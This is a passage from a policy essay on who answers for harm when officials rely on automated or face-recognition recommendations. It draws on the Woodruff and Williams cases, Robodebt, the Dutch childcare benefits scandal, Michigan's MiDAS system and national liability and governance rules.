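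The warrant was a better defence, because a warrant that appears valid normally protects the officer who obtained it. American police need probable cause for an arrest, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed a crime. To overcome the warrant's protection, Woodruff had to show that Oliver had made false statements or left out facts, deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth, and that this affected whether there was probable cause. She pointed to three omissions.

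| What the warrant request left out | What Oliver knew | Why the argument failed |
|---|---|---|
| The lineup photograph was eight years old | Nothing showed that she knew its age | She had not left it out deliberately or recklessly, and Woodruff did not explain why it mattered |
| Woodruff had a tattoo on her upper right arm | She had reviewed the report that mentioned it | The tattoo might have been small, faded or out of view, and leaving it out was at most negligent |
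| Woodruff was eight months pregnant | Nothing showed that she knew | She could not deliberately leave out a fact she did not know |

The ruling on the tattoo is the least convincing. The tattoo might have been out of view, but that was for the magistrate to consider, and the magistrate could not do so without knowing about it. The judge said mentioning it might have been best practice.

Woodruff also argued that Oliver could have driven fifteen minutes to her house and seen that she was pregnant. The judge replied that the court had to assess the warrant on the contents of the sworn statement. Woodruff had cited no applicable law requiring an officer who knew of no evidence of innocence to investigate further. Oliver's failure to make an easy check therefore did not help Woodruff in court, although such a failure counts heavily against an official morally.

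The court did not decide whether the face-recognition search had undermined probable cause. The American Civil Liberties Union argued in a brief that it had, but Woodruff's side expressly declined to adopt that argument. Judge Levy found much in the brief troubling, and added in a footnote that Oliver would probably have had qualified immunity anyway.

Qualified immunity protects American officials from paying damages unless they violated a right so clearly established that every reasonable official would have known it. Showing that a right was clearly established usually requires an earlier case with similar facts, and nobody had cited one about face recognition. Because the judge left the question open, her ruling does not supply such a case for later lawsuits against detectives either.

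The problem also arises with older methods. In June 2026, another Michigan federal judge granted a detective immunity over a photo lineup, according to Law360's *Mich. Judge Tosses Exonerated Man's Civil Rights Suit* (2026). The man who sued had spent about six years in prison before prosecutors agreed to vacate his conviction. The judge found no sufficiently close precedent, although there was also DNA evidence against the man.

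Woodruff's lawyer said an appeal was planned (White, *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*). No appeal ruling seems to have followed by autumn 2026.

### Why the lineup added so little

The ACLU's *Woodruff v. Oliver* (2024) makes the argument that the court left open. A face-recognition system looks for similar faces, so even a false match is likely to resemble the culprit. If police put the wrongly matched person in a lineup with people who look less like the culprit, the witness may well choose that person. On this view, neither the match nor the lineup provides probable cause.

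The effect can be large. Take a match that has a 30% chance of being right before the lineup, and a witness who would recognise the real culprit 80% of the time. If the witness would pick an innocent stranger 10% of the time, a positive identification raises the chance that the match is right to 77%. If the witness would pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, the same identification raises it only to 41%. (The figures are invented.)

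Several approvals can therefore provide very little assurance. Two analysts and a manager endorsed the match, the victim chose the face the search had found, and three more officials approved paperwork based largely on these steps. Each could reasonably have been reassured by the others.

Benefits officers can make the same mistake. If Ms Rowe opened the payroll record only to confirm that it contained the £1,140, she would be checking the flag against the data that produced it. The filing date would help her judge whether that figure belongs to June.

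### The Williams settlement and later investigations

Detroit police had already wrongly arrested Robert Williams for a 2018 theft of watches from a shop. They matched him to a blurry image, and a shop employee who was not present at the theft picked him from six photographs. Police held him for thirty hours. His lawsuit alleged that the detective had misled the magistrate by omitting information, and that the city had no face-recognition policy at the time, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

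The city paid Williams $300,000 and settled in June 2024. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. City of Detroit* and the local news outlet BridgeDetroit describe the main terms:

- Police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face-recognition result.
- They may not hold a lineup based solely on such a result, without independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime.
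- The department must train its officers on the technology for four years.
- It must audit every case since February 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

The court can enforce these terms until June 2028. The restriction on lineups matters most in Woodruff's situation. Detroit's 2019 policy already prohibited arrests based only on a match and allowed penalties up to dismissal, but a detective could argue that a lineup supplied the extra evidence. Now the detective needs independent evidence before the lineup. It is much easier for a supervisor to check whether that evidence exists than to judge whether the detective was "careful".

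The department had begun changing its procedures after Woodruff sued in August 2023. At the time, its leaders defended the software and criticised the detective and the handling of the lineup, according to Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues*. Although Oliver had requested the warrant, she had neither chosen the lineup photographs nor written the procedures that allowed them, so some of that criticism belonged with the department.

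Detroit police used face recognition 28 times in 2024 and nine times in 2025, a 91% drop from 2023. Only one of the nine searches produced a lead. The department attributes the decrease to the stricter rules. Its *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) records no searches that violated policy between January and 12 April. That is encouraging, but Woodruff's arrest went wrong mainly because of what police did after the search. The audit would be more informative. A spokesperson confirmed that it was complete but could not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary.

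A Detroit officer who breaks the new rules could lose her job but keep her immunity, because American courts do not treat a breach of department policy as proof that an officer violated a clearly established constitutional right. A settlement does not create a precedent either.

A lawsuit in North Dakota may test how much written warnings matter. Angela Lipps spent nearly six months in jail after police in Fargo linked her to bank thefts through a face-recognition search. She says she had never been to the state and the detective, Lucas Heck, had no other evidence connecting her to the crime. According to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, her complaint cites policies against relying on a match alone. The policies are those of the state and neighbouring West Fargo, which ran the software, so Heck could argue that they did not bind him. No court has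 ruled on her allegations.

### Who pays and for what degree of fault

| Legal system | Who usually pays the injured person | When the official may have to pay |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal civil rights claims | The city or agency, often in a settlement | After violating a clearly established right, if the employer does not cover the award |
| England, misfeasance in public office | The official or the employer | After abusing a public power in bad faith |
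| Germany, state liability | The state | If the state seeks repayment after intent or gross negligence |
| Italy, liability to the treasury | The public body | If the Court of Auditors finds that intent or gross negligence caused a public loss |

In the United States, a claimant can fail against both the official and the city. Michael Oliver, who is not the detective in Woodruff's case, also sued Detroit over a false match. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*, the detective in his case claimed qualified immunity, and the defence argued that Oliver had not proved a city policy or custom caused the violation. If both arguments had succeeded, nobody would have owed him damages under federal civil rights law. The defendants withdrew their motion in March 2024, and the parties settled.

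Lipps is seeking punitive damages from Heck personally. American law does not allow them against a city in this type of case, so a claimant who wants them has to sue the individual.

In England, Mr Osei could sue for misfeasance in public office, which Australian and Canadian courts also recognise as a civil wrong. He would have to show that Ms Rowe intended to injure him, or that she acted unlawfully while knowing, or not caring, that she had no power to do so and would probably cause harm. In *Three Rivers*, a case about the supervision of a failed bank, the House of Lords confirmed that the official must have actually known of the risk. Not opening a record is carelessness, so the claim would fail. English courts have also been reluctant to allow negligence claims over benefit decisions. In practice, he might get his benefit back and a small discretionary payment.

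German law separates compensation from personal fault more clearly. Under section 839 of the Civil Code and Article 34 of the Basic Law, the state pays for harm caused by an official's negligent breach of a duty owed to the injured person. It can recover the money from the official only for intent or gross negligence, which roughly means disregarding something that should have been obvious to anyone. The injured person can lose the claim by carelessly failing to use an available appeal. This seems better for AI triage than the American approach, because the state can compensate a claimant for an ordinary mistake without ruining the official who made it.

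Italian officials are liable to the treasury for losses they cause to public funds. From July 2020 until the end of 2025, a temporary rule made them liable for their actions only if they intended the harm, but they remained liable if they were grossly negligent in failing to act. The rule was meant to encourage officials who were afraid to sign anything.

Law 1 of January 2026 restored gross negligence as the general threshold for liability and defined it more narrowly. Gross negligence now covers manifest breaches of the law and misreadings of the facts, including asserting something that the file indisputably rules out. Except in cases of intent or unlawful enrichment, the official pays at most 30% of the loss and no more than two years' gross salary.

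The "solely responsible" rule in Italy's 2025 AI law, which Galetta and D'Ancona describe, should not be read as removing this fault threshold. An official's liability to the treasury also protects public money rather than claimants. If she wrongly clears a fraudulent claim, the treasury loses money immediately, but if she wrongly suspends an honest claimant, the treasury loses nothing until it pays compensation. She therefore has a financial reason to follow a fraud flag.

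### Discipline and criminal misconduct

An employer can discipline an official for much less than any of these laws require. If the rules require Ms Rowe to open the payroll record before suspending a benefit, her manager can warn her for skipping that step even when the flag was right. The specific rule has to exist beforehand, because an instruction like "Use your professional judgement" lets a manager wait to see how the case turned out before deciding what she should have done.

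The response should also match the failing. Under the police conduct regulations in England and Wales, misconduct means a breach serious enough to justify disciplinary action, and supervisors can deal with lesser mistakes through reflection and learning. Reflection and learning would also suit an isolated missed check in a benefits office. Repeatedly ignoring a clear rule, or falsely recording that a check took place, is more serious.

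Criminal liability is much less likely, because Ms Rowe's oversight falls far short of misconduct in public office. This common-law offence in England and Wales requires wilful neglect of duty or wilful misconduct, without reasonable excuse, serious enough to be an abuse of the public's trust.

The Law Commission recommended replacing the offence in 2020. In September 2025 the government introduced the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, which proposed two statutory offences instead, one for seriously improper acts by people in public office and one for breaches of a duty to prevent death or serious injury. The second would be more relevant to a social worker who closes a child's case because of a low score than to a benefits officer. In January 2026 the government postponed the Bill's remaining stages in the House of Commons amid a dispute over the intelligence services. The common-law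 offence continues to apply to anything done before a replacement takes effect.

### Why following the recommendation is safer

An official choosing whether to override a recommendation does not know which result she will later have to explain. Her position may look like this:

| | The recommendation was right | The recommendation was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **She followed it** | No blame and little credit | Some blame, shared with the tool and whoever approved it |
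| **She overrode it** | Heavy personal blame for rejecting a correct warning | No blame, but perhaps no credit because the harm never happened |

Her two possible mistakes do not cost her the same. Let *q* be the chance, as she sees it, that the recommendation is right. Let *F* be the penalty for following a wrong recommendation, and *O* the penalty for overriding a right one. Following has an expected cost to her of (1 − *q*)*F*, and overriding has an expected cost of *qO*. She protects herself by following whenever:

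*q* > *F* / (*F* + *O*)

If the penalty for wrongly overriding a recommendation is nine times the penalty for wrongly approving one, the official is safer approving any suspension that she thinks has more than a 10% chance of being correct. That would include a suspension she considered 85% likely to be wrong.

The public interest might require a very different threshold. If wrongly suspending a benefit does three times as much damage as wrongly paying it, the same calculation says to suspend only when the flag is more than 75% likely to be right. Only 60% of the high-band flags in Ms Rowe's department are right, so a flag alone would not justify a suspension. (The penalties and the relative damage are invented.)

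The incentive is not always this strong. A wrongly suspended claimant is likely to complain, while a fraudulent claim that an official clears may never be discovered. The incentive is probably stronger in child protection, where rejecting a correct warning can lead to a child's death. A detective who declined to pursue Woodruff after the analysts and the victim had all pointed to her would also have found that decision hard to justify if she had been guilty.

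### How jurors judge professionals who reject AI advice

Experiments on medical negligence provide some evidence for this pattern of blame. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice.

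Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the AI's advice to give the standard dose than for rejecting it. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, rejecting that advice did not protect the doctor in the same way. Jurors therefore seem to care about both ordinary practice and the AI's advice, and a professional who follows the AI does not automatically look careless.

Radiology offers a closer parallel to a rejected warning. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) presented participants with a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or lung cancer. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if an AI system had detected the problem than if it had also missed it. They judged the radiologist less harshly when told how often the system raised false alarms.

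An official who overrides a correct recommendation could expect a similar reaction from the public, and perhaps from a manager or parliamentary committee. The finding about false alarms suggests that an agency could protect officials who make reasonable overrides by recording the error rate beside each recommendation. Someone judging Ms Rowe would then see that flags of the type she rejected were wrong four times in ten.

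The studies are a weaker guide to whether Ms Rowe would have to pay damages. The participants read short descriptions instead of sitting through a trial, and they judged doctors under the ordinary rules of negligence. Officials have immunities or higher fault thresholds, and a judge often decides their cases without a jury. The harm was also different. A radiologist who misses a cancer fails to act, like a social worker who closes a dangerous case, but Ms Rowe harmed Mr Osei by acting. Participants in an experiment on wrongful suspensions might have less sympathy for an official who followed the system.

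### A test of reasonable reliance

A fair test would judge an official by what she knew and could do at the time, whatever the outcome. Her reliance on a recommendation is reasonable if she can answer yes to four questions:

1. Did she use the recommendation for a purpose it was fit for, given the error rate and any warnings she knew about?
2. Did she deal with any contrary evidence that she had seen?
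3. Did she make the checks that were easy in relation to the possible harm, using information that could reveal an error?
4. Did she choose a less harmful action if one was available and would have served the purpose?

This is stricter than the law Judge Levy applied, which required Detective Oliver only to avoid deliberate or reckless falsehoods. It is meant for managers and disciplinary panels, which can require better work without making the official liable for every mistake. On these questions, Oliver's weakest points would be the tattoo and the lack of independent evidence. Her employer's rules at the time would count in her favour.

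In the original benefits case, Ms Rowe passes the second question because she had seen nothing that contradicted the flag. The first is less clear. The department recommended suspension because of the flag and never told her the error rate, but the word "probable" should have made her cautious. She fails the third because she did not open the payroll record, and the fourth because she could have asked Mr Osei for evidence before stopping his income.

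Her reliance was therefore unreasonable, but not grossly so. She should explain the decision, and her manager could reasonably require training or give her a warning if the rules had told her to check. In Germany the state would have a weak case for recovering from her any compensation it paid. If she had known the error rate and still approved flags without looking, a court might well consider that gross negligence.

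The same test has to protect her when she rejects the system's recommendation. Suppose she opens the record, sees the late filing date and asks Mr Osei for evidence instead of suspending his benefit. He later turns out to have been hiding earnings. The department has lost a month's payment, but she checked the file and chose a sensible way to resolve a real doubt. If her manager reprimands her anyway, her colleagues will learn to approve whatever the system flags.

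## Accountability of managers and system owners

Ms Rowe's manager can reprimand her, but somebody more senior decided to leave the error rate off her screen and to suspend benefits before asking questions. Those decisions were partly the job of the system owner, the manager or senior official who answers for a system's adoption, settings and monitoring. After three large failures in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan, investigators and courts had to decide what people in such positions should answer for.

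None of the three failures involved the kind of AI used today. Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Michigan system mainly applied fixed rules, and the Dutch benefits office combined harsh rules with a risk score. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* said Robodebt "was not technically an AI system".

### Robodebt

Robodebt ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) explains that the scheme spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported to Centrelink, the benefits office. This works only for people with steady pay. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lost her job and claimed a benefit for the other 13, truthfully reporting that she earned nothing. The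 system would average her income to A$500 a fortnight and treat her as having hidden A$6,500.

Before Robodebt, Centrelink used its legal powers to obtain payslips in such cases. Claimants then had to find the payslips themselves, sometimes years later, or Centrelink would apply the averaged figure. About 526,000 people received a debt notice, according to Information Age's *Failure of government*.

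Front-line staff could see the fault in individual cases, because anyone who knew a claimant had worked irregularly could tell that the average was wrong. A former Centrelink employee quoted by Riotact (2023) wrote that staff had noticed this from the first day, and that managers told them to "shut up and just do our job". That is one person's account, but the public service commissioner, Gordon de Brouwer, also accepted that front-line and junior staff had properly raised concerns and that nobody had listened. Doubts had reached middle management before the launch. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes an assistant director who objected in 2014 to putting the proposal forward without testing.

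Senior officials were better placed than case handlers to know that the whole method was unlawful. Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. A case handler could recognise a wrong debt without knowing about that advice, while a departmental secretary, who runs a department, could ask for the advice and stop the scheme.

A royal commission used a sealed chapter of its July 2023 report to refer several people for further investigation. The Public Service Commission then examined 16 people and found that 12 had broken the public service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. They were former agency heads and executive or senior executive staff, not the people who handled individual debts.

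| Who | Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Kathryn Campbell, former secretary of the Department of Human Services | 12 breaches, including restarting averaging in 2017 when she knew, or ought to have known, that the debts might be inaccurate | Public naming; no sanction possible after leaving |
| Renée Leon, her successor | 13 breaches, including misrepresenting the department's legal position to the Ombudsman in 2019 | Public naming; no sanction possible after leaving |
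| Four serving public servants | Breaches of the code | Penalties ranging from reprimands and fines to demotion |
| Other former staff | Breaches of the code | No sanction |
| Mark Withnell, former general manager | Serious corrupt conduct for intentionally misleading another department in 2015 | Public finding; no referral to prosecutors |
| Serena Wilson, former deputy secretary | Serious corrupt conduct for intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017 | Public finding; no referral to prosecutors |

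These groups may overlap, because the commissioner named only the two secretaries. According to the Australian Public Service Commission, he reasoned that less senior people could lose their current jobs if named, even if their conduct had not merited dismissal. Anyone who has left must disclose the finding, if asked, when applying for public service work in the next five years. The taskforce thought some of those who left might well have faced dismissal had they stayed. Parliament had to amend the law in August 2024 to make clear that the commissioner could investigate former agency heads.

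In June 2024 the National Anti-Corruption Commission declined to investigate the six people referred to it, arguing that an investigation would duplicate other inquiries and that it could not impose a sanction itself, as IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* reported. It reversed that decision after its inspector criticised how its head had handled a conflict of interest. On 11 March 2026 the commission announced in *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* that it had found corrupt conduct by two of the six. It cleared the other four, including Campbell and the former prime minister Scott Morrison.

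The investigators did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because key admissions by the two were inadmissible in a criminal trial, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. Inquiries that can compel people to answer often face this difficulty. The answers reveal more about what happened, but a criminal court usually cannot use them against the person who gave them. A government that wants both a full explanation and a prosecution needs other evidence, such as emails and records from the time.

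Morrison benefited from a defence much like Ms Rowe's. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), investigators attributed his failure to realise that officials' advice was misleading to shortcomings in the departments. It may well be fair to excuse a minister who relies on advice that others have falsified. But a minister can order further legal advice and a benefits officer usually cannot, so it would be strange to hold the officer to a stricter standard.

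Ministers Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek treat the investigations as complete in their *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*. The Greens said the scheme's architects had "walked away scot-free" (The Point, *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers*, 2026). That claim overlooks the demotions and public findings, but no official has gone to prison, and the Commonwealth, not its officials, paid the claimants. It settled a class action for A$1.8 billion, including debt refunds and A$112 million in compensation, and agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million.

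### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded large repayments over small mistakes. A parent who could not prove they had paid a small part of their childcare costs might have to repay a whole year's benefit. From 2013, the authority also used a risk model to select applications for manual checks, and one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen.

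Officials who checked the selected applications received no explanation of the score. They could often see that a demand was out of proportion to the mistake, but the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. A case handler who refused to apply it would have been disobeying a rule that judges had approved. Centrelink's staff would have had a weaker excuse, because no court had approved averaging.

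Managers had a clearer warning. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser inside the authority, wrote that it had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice. A parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, concluded in December 2020 that the authority had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The report also criticised ministers, parliament and the courts.

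Politicians bore most of the personal consequences:

- Menno Snel, the junior finance minister, resigned in December 2019.
- Eric Wiebes, who had previously held that post, resigned as economy minister in January 2021.
- Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, gave up the leadership of the Labour Party that month.
- Prime Minister Mark Rutte's whole cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, though Rutte stayed on as caretaker and later formed another government.

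The finance ministry had itself filed a criminal complaint about the tax authority, but prosecutors announced in January 2021 that they would not open an investigation. They saw no evidence that individual officials had committed extortion or discrimination in office, and the authority, as part of the state, was immune from prosecution. The data protection regulator could still fine the authority, and imposed penalties of €2.75 million over its use of nationality data and €3.7 million over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters.

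A cabinet's resignation is a serious political consequence, but it does little to establish who received Palmen's memo and why they did nothing. A minister can accept responsibility for a whole department without anyone in it having to explain a particular decision.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. When an employer's records did not match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer used. If the claimant did not answer, the system could record a finding of fraud by itself. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and it could take the person's wages and tax refunds.

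The agency later reviewed 22,427 of these automated findings and concluded that 93% were wrong. In a wider review of fraud findings up to August 2015, it reported that 85% were wrong where the system had acted alone, and 44% were still wrong where a person had played some part. Human involvement may have prevented many errors, although staff may also have dealt with different kinds of cases.

The fully automated cases had no case handler who could have known anything. In the other cases, staff could have called the claimant before treating silence as an admission. Managers could have checked a sample of findings at any time, and by April 2015 they also faced a federal lawsuit over the system. The agency stopped making findings without human review that summer. The state replaced the agency's director in early 2017.

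In *Cahoo v SAS Analytics*, claimants sued software contractors and several agency officials, including managers. In 2019 a federal appeals court refused to grant the officials immunity at that stage and let the claimants pursue their claim that officials had denied them due process (proper notice and a fair chance to respond). In 2023, after the parties had gathered evidence, the court ruled that the remaining officials were immune. Such claims are very hard to win when many people helped design a process, because the claimant must show what each official personally did.

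In *Bauserman*, the Michigan Supreme Court held in 2022 that claimants could seek damages from the state itself for violating their rights under the state constitution. Michigan settled for $20 million later that year. The claimants did not have to prove which manager had made the mistake.

### Rules that name a system owner

Some governments now require agencies to name a responsible person before anything goes wrong. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA)'s *Standard for accountability* requires each Australian federal agency to choose at least one accountable official, who answers for how the agency carries out the national policy on AI. This official must notify the DTA of any new high-risk use of AI and respond to its questions. The use does not need the DTA's approval, and the standard states that notification is not meant to prevent it.

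Each AI use that the policy covers must also have an accountable use case owner. The owner must conduct an impact assessment, monitor the system regularly and repeat the assessment when required. The agency records the owner's name in a register, which it shares with the DTA every six months. If Ms Rowe worked in such an agency, an investigator could look up her tool and find out whom to ask about the missing error rate.

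The standard sets no penalty for neglecting these duties, but a system owner who did so might breach the code of conduct, which requires care and diligence. Of the 97 Robodebt breaches, 42 were breaches of that requirement. An agency may also split the role between its business and technology staff or let the owner delegate tasks. Under a rule from the Robodebt inquiry, the Australian Public Service Commission distinguishes delegating a function from delegating accountability, so an owner may ask an analyst to test the tool but is still accountable if nobody tests it.

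A bigger weakness is that the register might not have covered Robodebt. The register's technology categories are generative AI, machine learning, natural language processing and computer vision, and dividing annual income by 26, as Robodebt did, fits none of them. An agency that wants to learn from Robodebt should also register simple rules that can lead to consequential actions.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making avoids this gap because it also covers rule-based systems that assist or replace an official's judgement. The directive normally makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of a programme responsible for the system that programme uses. Before launch, this person must complete and publish an algorithmic impact assessment, which assigns the system to one of four impact levels. They must also have the system tested for bias, monitor its results, train staff and give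 people a way to challenge decisions. At the two highest levels, as Green notes, a human must make the final decision.

If a department breaks the directive, the Treasury Board can apply any measure that Canada's Financial Administration Act allows, but an individual will not necessarily face discipline. The duties also depend on how a department describes its software. For example, if Canada's immigration department is right that Chinook only displays data, nobody has to assess it under the directive.

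The US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It requires each major federal agency to have a Chief AI Officer and sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The agency must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply.

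The memorandum's main sanction is that an agency must stop using high-impact AI that does not meet the minimum practices. It sets no personal penalty for the Chief AI Officer, who can waive a practice in writing if following it would increase risks overall or seriously obstruct critical work, but must report the waiver to the budget office. Stopping the system protects future claimants better than fining one manager would, but somebody first has to notice the failure and admit to it. The memorandum does not cover state agencies such as Michigan's.

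### Justifying the tool before anyone uses it

Naming a system owner makes it easier to find someone to question, but it does not establish that the agency should be using the tool. Green proposes that an agency first justify in writing its use of an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, with evidence that the algorithm suits the task and that the planned human oversight works. The agency would have to publish the justification and could not use the algorithm until the justification had passed public review. Green would reject a tool that is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, even with a human reviewer.

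Ms Rowe's department would need more than its finding that four in ten high-band flags are wrong. It would also have to test how many of those its officers catch. Suppose it gives officers 1,000 closed cases under normal working conditions, 400 of them wrongly flagged, and they catch 100. The department would then have to ask the public to accept 300 wrongful suspensions for every 1,000 flags. It would probably redesign the screen instead. (The number of errors caught is invented.)

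One drawback of the proposal is that it would delay useful tools. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, children had fewer injuries after child-protection teams were given a risk score. The rule would also have to permit limited trials with safeguards, because an agency cannot collect evidence about how its officials use a tool unless some of them try it.

Approval also doesn't guarantee a sound decision, especially when the approvers are poorly informed. The Dutch parliament itself passed the harsh benefits law. Australia's Cabinet approved Robodebt, but Withnell had misled another department while officials were preparing the Cabinet submission. Green's reviewers would therefore need access to the agency's test results and legal advice, rather than a summary by the project's supporters.

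### Random audits of reviewers

A system that passes review can still fail in use, so an agency could regularly re-examine a random sample of its officials' decisions, including those in which they accepted the system's recommendation. An auditor would read the original records and reach a view before seeing what the system and the official had concluded.

Such audits need not take much staff time. Suppose Ms Rowe's department has 20 officers who each handle 500 high-band flags a year, and it audits 40 decisions by each officer. At 15 minutes per decision, this takes 200 hours a year. If an officer does not open the payroll record in one file out of ten, the chance that the audit misses all of those files is only about 1.5% (0.9 to the power of 40). The audit would probably not help Mr Osei himself, since his case has just an 8% chance of being sampled.

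The results also help locate the fault. If one officer skips the record far more often than her colleagues with similar cases, her supervisor should talk to her. If all 20 skip it, the caseload, the screen or the training is a more likely cause, and disciplining one officer would be unfair.

The department must not let the system owner keep the results private, because they may embarrass the owner. The Robodebt royal commission recommended a separate body to "monitor and audit" automated decisions for fairness, bias and usability, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*. IDM reported in 2024 that the government had not established one.

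### Making the agency pay whoever was at fault

Another proposal would make the agency compensate people for wrongful actions without requiring proof that any individual was careless. This would suit Mr Osei, who lost the same amount whether the error began with an officer, an analyst or a contractor. The Dutch government did something similar when it promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim of the benefits scandal.

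Liability of this kind also gives the agency a financial reason to prevent errors. With 10,000 high-band flags a year, Ms Rowe's department can expect about 4,000 to be wrong. If each wrongful suspension costs the claimant £300, the total could reach £1.2 million. Opening the payroll record for every flag would take about 333 hours, or roughly £8,300 at £25 an hour. A department that had to cover claimants' losses would save money if the check prevented just 28 of the 4,000 suspensions. At present the claimants bear most of those losses, and the check looks like an avoidable expense. (The costs are invented.)

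Compensation would come from taxpayers, however, and a manager who does not pay it may not change anything. A large bill could also reduce the budget for checking claims. Robodebt cost the Commonwealth billions, but that alone did not identify who had misled others. An agency also needs to avoid the opposite error of never suspending a benefit for fear of a compensation claim. Compensation therefore works best when the agency charges it to the programme that caused the loss and the system owner has to explain the total each year.

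### Keeping responsibility at the front line

If the agency always pays for mistakes and the system owner always answers for them, officials might reasonably wonder why they should look at a case closely. The argument for keeping some responsibility with Ms Rowe is that she may be the only person who looks at Mr Osei's file before his payments stop. Research described earlier suggests that people check recommendations more thoroughly when they expect to explain their decisions. A duty to exercise judgement also gives an official grounds for refusing an instruction that seems wrong.

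Robodebt shows the limits of this, because staff who took their responsibility seriously and reported the problem could not stop the scheme. One finding against Campbell was that she had allowed a culture that prevented proper consideration of such issues. An agency that wants its front-line staff to feel responsible should require somebody with power over the system to answer their reports in writing. The report and the reply would also show investigators when a manager learned of a fault.

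### Whether shared accountability leaves nobody answerable

One objection to giving duties to so many people is that if the officer, the supervisor, the system owner, the vendor and the agency are all accountable, each can blame the others, as happened after Robodebt. The Australian Public Service Commission repeatedly saw very senior leaders blame their peers, superiors and junior staff, and it concluded that no single person was accountable for the whole scheme. On this view, it would be better to hold one person responsible for everything.

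But one person would often lack the knowledge or power to prevent the failure, which is how moral crumple zones form. It is better to give each person a separate task than to divide the blame among them. If five people share a duty to "ensure the system is fair", each may expect another to act. If the system owner alone must display the error rate, the owner cannot excuse its absence by pointing out that Ms Rowe failed at her own task of opening a record.

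Someone affected by the decision should not have to work out this division. Mr Osei could complain to the department, which would owe him a complete answer and would then settle internally who had failed to do what. The head of the department would answer for any duty that nobody had assigned. Failing to assign a duty is the head's own fault, so this would not be blaming the head for Ms Rowe's carelessness, the mistake Thompson warned against.

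Investigators can establish afterwards what each person contributed, as the individual Robodebt findings show, but the process is slow. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme heard 115 witnesses and received over 958,000 documents, and the last corruption findings came more than six years after the scheme ended. Most wrongful suspensions will never receive that attention. A department could answer many of the same questions from a dated list of who decided each setting, which would take minutes to keep.

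The objection is stronger when the responsible people have left, because a clear list of duties achieves little if a manager can escape every sanction by retiring. Governments could keep findings on former officials' records for longer, or allow fines after they leave for serious breaches committed in office. These penalties would need fair procedures and a high threshold, or officials might avoid difficult posts.

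### Dividing the duties in Mr Osei's case

Dividing the duties in Mr Osei's case requires a few more facts. Suppose the company that built the tool knew from another customer that late payroll returns caused false flags, but did not tell the department. The department's analysts had reported an error rate of four in ten to the system owner. Ms Rowe's supervisor had never checked whether officers opened payroll records. The head of the department had approved the policy of suspending payments before asking for evidence.

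| Who | What they failed to do | A fair response |
|---|---|---|
| Case handler (Ms Rowe) | Open the payroll record; ask for evidence before suspending | An explanation and training, or a warning if the rules required the check |
| Supervisor | Check how officers reviewed flags | An explanation; regular audits of the team |
| System owner | Show the error rate and the filing date on the screen, or stop recommending suspension | Discipline if they knew of the error rate and did nothing |
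| Vendor | Report a known cause of false flags | Repairs at its own cost, and damages if the contract required disclosure |
| Agency | Adopt a less harmful policy; restore the money promptly | An apology, compensation and a change of policy |

None of these failures excuses another, but they differ greatly in scale. If a quarter of the department's 4,000 wrong flags each year come from late returns, showing the filing date could have exposed about 1,000 of them. Ms Rowe handles one flag in twenty, so she would meet about 50. (The quarter is invented.)

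Responsibility also depends on whether warnings are passed on. If the company had told the system owner about late returns in January, the company would be largely cleared of this failure and the owner would be more at fault. If the analysts had withheld the error rate, the owner could point to that, but would still have to explain why nobody had asked for test results before launch. If the owner had told every officer to check the filing date and Ms Rowe had ignored the instruction, Ms Rowe would bear more of the fault.

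The supervisor's accountability depends on what the supervisor could change. Choosing to set a forty-second limit would be much worse than failing to audit, but passing on the department head's limit after objecting in writing would not be. Mr Osei's former employer also contributed by filing late, but it had no control over what the department did with the return.

The department should compensate Mr Osei before it finishes deciding any of this, and correct his record before anyone retrains the model. Because of the letter from his employer, the system owner also has a duty to search for everyone else whose benefit the department stopped because of a late payroll return. Ms Rowe has no means of doing that search.
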